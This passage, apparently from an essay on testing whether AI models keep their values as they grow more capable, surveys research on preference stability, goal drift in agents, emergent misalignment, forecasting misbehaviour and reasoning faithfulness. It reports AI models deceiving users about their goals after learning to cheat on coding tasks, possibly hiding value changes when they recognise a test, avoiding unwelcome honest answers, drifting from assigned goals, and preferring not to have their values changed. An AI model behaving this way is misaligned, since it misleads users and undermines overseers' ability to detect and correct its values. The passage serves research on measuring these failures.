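7. Run the whole test on a control, a copy of the later model whose values the researchers have deliberately changed. They should also train another copy for just as long on harmless material, because any extra training can have side effects. One of Kaplan's models refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests after training on nothing but correct medical advice.

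The researchers should run the later model and its altered copy both with and without written reasoning before each answer, because a test that always allows reasoning could miss a change. When three-quarters of the medical advice was harmful, one of Kaplan's models gave almost normal answers if it could reason first. With reasoning switched off, it was 30 percentage points less likely to turn down extra resources or influence for itself.

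Even the best judges may be less capable than the model they are predicting. Kaplan argues that this matters less than it seems when the aim is to detect a change, because a judge's mistakes affect both sides of the comparison equally and cancel out. The same applies here if the researchers score one set of predictions against both the later model and its altered copy. The argument fails if the change is entirely in something the judges can't see, or if a model hides the change because it recognises the test.

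Predictions can fail even when values haven't changed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows mathematically that an AI's behaviour in familiar settings may fit several accounts of its beliefs about the world, and that these can imply different choices in a new setting. The hospital agent might use the flaw because it cares less about other people's property than the earlier model did, or because it knows that the other company has given permission. Stating such facts in the description of each situation removes some of this uncertainty, but sometimes a judge can only rule out certain choices.

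### An example with 200 choices

Suppose there are 200 choices with two options each, so guessing would get about 100 right. Judges who don't see the earlier model's record get 124 right, and judges who see it get 150. Mayne and colleagues express this kind of improvement as a share of the possible improvement. Here, the judges who see the record get 26 more right out of a possible 76, a gain of 34%.

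To check whether luck could explain this, the researchers look at the choices on which the two groups of judges disagreed. Suppose there were 70, and the judges with the record were right on 48 of them. If the record were useless, they would be right on about 35 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 (half the square root of 70). A result of 48 is 3.1 standard deviations above 35, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

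That calculation assumes 200 separate situations. If many were rewordings of each other, the results would be less certain than they look. Kaplan found that rewordings could triple the variance of a comparison. That would widen the margin from 4.2 to about 7.2. The score of 48 would be 1.8 margins above 35, a gap that could well be luck.

The researchers then train a copy of the later model to put its operator's profits above honesty, and score the same predictions against the copy's choices. The table shows one version of the test with everyday choices, in which honesty and profit seldom conflict, and another with choices in which they often do.

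| | Everyday choices | Honesty against profit |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on which the altered copy differs from the later model | 8 | 80 |
| Later model: right without the record | 124 | 124 |
| Later model: right with the record | 150 | 150 |
| Later model: gain | 34% | 34% |
| Altered copy: right without the record | 124 | 116 |
| Altered copy: right with the record | 146 | 110 |
| Altered copy: gain | 29% | −7% |

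The later model appears to pass both versions equally well, but on everyday choices the altered copy also passes, even though the researchers deliberately changed its values. The copy makes the same choice as the later model in 192 cases out of 200, so their scores can't differ by more than eight, and the copy was almost certain to pass if the later model did. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the later model's pass on everyday choices is not evidence that it kept the earlier model's values.

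The altered copy fails the test when honesty and profit conflict. In the 80 cases where the two models choose differently, any prediction that is right about one must be wrong about the other. Judges with the record were right about the later model in 60 of these cases, and therefore right about the copy in only 20. In these cases, the later model's pass is evidence that it did not change in the way the copy did.

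A model could keep putting honesty above profit but stop caring about anyone outside the conversation, and this version of the test might not detect the change. Researchers would need several kinds of altered copies: one that has lost a value, one that gives the same values different weights, and one that applies them to fewer people. Each kind should come in several strengths, like Kaplan's mixtures of harmful and correct advice, so that researchers can say how large a change their test could miss.

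## What has been measured in AI systems so far

Nobody appears to have run the whole test on an AI system, but researchers have tried several parts of it. They have compared the preferences of weaker and stronger models, tracked models' opinions during training, given agents long tasks, and used extra training to change models' behavior. They have also checked whether models' written reasoning explains their answers. Recent models often identify their situation as a likely test, so all of these results are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

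### Preferences in weaker and stronger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then tried to place all the outcomes on a single scale of utility, or how much a model prefers each one.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If *x* has an average of 1.2 and a spread of 0.8, while *y* has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.6, the chance is Φ(0.8), or about 79%. If a model's choices are erratic, no set of averages and spreads will predict them well.

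Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also had preferences more like one another's, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attributed to overlapping training data.

Strong models can agree with each other and still disagree with the weaker models that came before them, so this result does not show that values hold steady as capability grows. If a weak model's preferences are partly random, it also has few settled values for a later model to keep. Mazeika and colleagues compared models side by side and did not try to predict a later model's choices from an earlier one's.

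Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model would come to prefer an outcome it currently ranked lower. Larger models were more averse to the bigger reversals. They do not take this as evidence that current models resist retraining, but a model that prefers to keep its values will presumably also prefer to keep any bad values it has.

These models only had to state a preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences. When they chose between professional tasks, capability was only weakly linked to fewer cycles once the researchers left out models that strongly favoured the option in a particular position.

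Some of the models' preferences look like human ones. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was dull, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors, and this difference grew with capability. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker. Most people can understand an employee who does either, but neither preference is an obvious result of what developers reward, and the second could leave people without advice they need. Wang and colleagues did not give people the same choices, so nobody knows how closely the models' preferences match those of humans.

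In the professional tasks, models of similar capability tended to have similar preferences. Some preferences may therefore change with capability, though differences in training could also explain the pattern. A comparison within one company's line of models would be more informative. Anthropic has published measurements of this kind in the reports that accompany its Claude models, but according to Wang and colleagues, they cover only five features of a task, such as its difficulty and urgency.

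Critics have questioned whether even a single model has one set of preferences. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that asking moral questions in several phrasings revealed inconsistencies that one phrasing would have hidden. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found that the surrounding task mattered more than the phrasing. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, either with no task or while the models worked on a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. In one model, changing the task significantly altered preferences between countries in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%.

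Trhlik and colleagues also fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, much as Mazeika and colleagues had. Rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another. For example, a model might treat one outcome as twice as good as another in a news article and nearly five times as good in a Reddit post.

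In six of the seven world regions tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when the task was a school essay. It did so in two regions when the task was a video script, and in no regions in the other three settings. Its rankings changed with the task more than those of the other four models, and the smallest model's rankings changed least.

In terms of the human argument, these models kept roughly the same repertoire and broad order of values, while the weight they gave each value appeared to change without any growth in capability. A model writing a Reddit post may instead choose what it predicts a Reddit user would choose, and Trhlik and colleagues did not separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. Either way, researchers who record an earlier model's values in one setting and a later model's in another could mistake the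 change of setting for value drift.

It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted the same models' other choices with 94.4% accuracy. But Wang and colleagues report that attempts to use such preferences to get better work out of the models had no reliable effect. Predicting the models' other choices is a sort of blind prediction, but the predictor was a formula fitted to very similar choices, whereas a reader of Homer has to predict how a character will act in a new situation.

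### Opinions during training

*Value Drifts* follows four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, preference optimisation, it is shown pairs of answers and learns to favour the one that people liked better. The researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training.

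Stances changed most in the first stage, and the direction of the change depended on the training examples. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration after training on real conversations with chatbots, and this shift occurred within the first 9% of the training. The same original model became 15 points more likely to support immigration after training on a set of artificial tasks instead.

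The second stage usually changed the model's stances less than the first. The researchers attribute this to the training data, where the preferred and rejected answers tended to take nearly the same stance. When they created pairs of answers with clearly different stances, the second stage could change the model's stance too. With ordinary data, one method still made supportive answers about climate change 27 points more likely.

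The usual pattern resembles Inglehart's account of how people form their values when young. But these models kept their stances largely because little in the later training pushed against them, and the historical argument needs values that survived real strain. The researchers also did not set out to make the models more capable between the two stages. Their method could be used on a training run with that aim, but the results so far do not test Soares's prediction.

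### Goals over long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal it was given. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. They then used news articles and emails from investors to press the agent towards the other goal, without ordering it to change.

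The researchers measured the share of its budget that each agent invested in the right stocks, with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Telling agents to ignore the competing goal greatly reduced drift.

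In a harder version, agents had to pursue profits for a while and then return to their main goal of cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell enough of the stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds.

The length of the task did not seem to be the main cause, since agents drifted much less when the researchers replaced the first phase with equally long meaningless text. They drifted more when the record was full of examples of the agent answering with nonsense, which suggests that agents copy patterns from their own past behaviour. Arike and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive.

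Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Under the original pressure, models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly drifted. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment. In one version, other models identified the right goal and bought the right stocks with new money, but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

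These experiments resemble how people gained power in one respect, because the agents build up a record of past work without further training. Inherited drift also looks a little like culture, in which newcomers adopt the habits of those before them. But minimising emissions is an assigned goal, more like a soldier's orders than Achilles' pride, and Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test goals that models acquired in training. The agents' power also changed little during a run.

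Drift from an assigned goal can be an improvement. Menon and colleagues also had agents manage the queue in a hospital emergency room and told them to put insured patients first. The agents then came under pressure, from patients' deaths and from administrators' messages, to put the sickest first instead. An agent that gave in would score as having drifted, but most people would probably approve.

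### Emergent misalignment as a control case

Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly, provides something close to the altered copies such a test needs. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Evans says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the model went on to deceive people, give malicious advice and praise the Nazis.

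Training on secure versions of the same code did not have this effect. The effect also mostly disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. The harm to an unsuspecting user seems to have mattered more than the code itself. The change was only partial, since the same model could answer a question helpfully on one occasion and maliciously on another.

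Few people seem to have expected this result. In a small survey, the researchers asked people to predict it without revealing it, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans also knows of no theory that had predicted it. Much like Marks and colleagues, he now suggests that the model settles on a generally bad character, an explanation that is easy to follow once one knows the result.

Emergent misalignment also shows that a model's apparent values can change while its behaviour remains intelligible. The altered model resembles a villain, which is an easily recognisable kind of character. Someone who read only its answers could attribute a familiar motive to it and would have no reason to suspect that it had recently behaved quite differently.

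Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect was worse in larger models, and stopping training early usually prevented it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen datasets and found no clear link between the effect and model size. It also found that two models could misbehave about equally often overall but differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, so a single score can fail to show a large shift.

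Incidental features of the data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the lengths of the answers. *Position* (2026) reports that after models were trained to express odd but harmless tastes, between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used harmful code. Some of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may therefore have little to do with learning to harm people.

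In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well forecasters could predict whether training would increase a model's misbehaviour. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured whether 16 kinds of misbehaviour increased. Forecasters saw the training data and a description of the model, but not the outcome. A forecaster's score was how often it rated a random case in which misbehaviour increased as riskier than a random case in which it did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

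Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when Chen and colleagues asked them for a forecast. Models that forecast changes in their own behaviour did worse than chance. A program that combined four signals scored 0.80: how often the kind of misbehaviour being forecast had emerged in earlier training runs, how strongly the data encouraged it, how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour of any kind, and how often the model already misbehaved. The researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, so they may have missed changes in how models act on longer tasks.

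Hunter and colleagues also found that the side effects of training were hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.35 at most, barely better than forecasts based on human psychology. For example, training models to reason from moral duties increased their concern for self-preservation.

Measurements of a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt can predict more. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the activity for each prompt, before training, with the average for the harmful training data. The further the activity was from that average, the less malicious the model's answer to the prompt tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activity before training could predict how well-behaved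 the answers were afterwards.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data, and they dispute explanations in which the model takes on an evil persona. They did not find the same pattern when they simply told models to act as an evil character. This matters for the human argument because people have an everyday sense of how a villain behaves, but no such sense of the distances between patterns of activity.

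The forecasting studies come closest to a blind test of whether observers can foresee a change in values. However, forecasters worked from the training data or the model's internal activity rather than a record of its earlier choices. Apart from the small survey that Evans mentions, the studies also didn't test how well people would forecast these changes. The training changed how models behaved without making them much more capable, so the studies show how a control could fail the test rather than the effect of growing power.

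### Whether stated reasons explain the answer

Readers of Homer learn about motives partly from what characters say about themselves. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example of unfaithful reasoning in which a model changes its answer because of a misleading hint but never mentions the hint.

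Such omissions are common. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are nevertheless more faithful than other models.

Another test is to remove a step from the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, it did so between 74% and 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. A step that doesn't change the answer may still be a genuine reason for it, just as a person with two good reasons for a decision would make the same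 decision with only one of them.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that a model's reasoning was less faithful to its answer when the model was less certain what to answer. If moral choices follow the same pattern, stated reasons will be least reliable in close dilemmas, the choices that reveal most about how a model weighs its values. This is still a guess, because many studies of faithfulness use problems such as arithmetic or judging whether a review is positive. Those studies also don't show whether a later model's reasons would help people tell that its values had changed.

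Written reasoning can still reveal what a model hides in its answer. Evans told 80,000 Hours about an Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked about its goals, the model wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this. It then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant.
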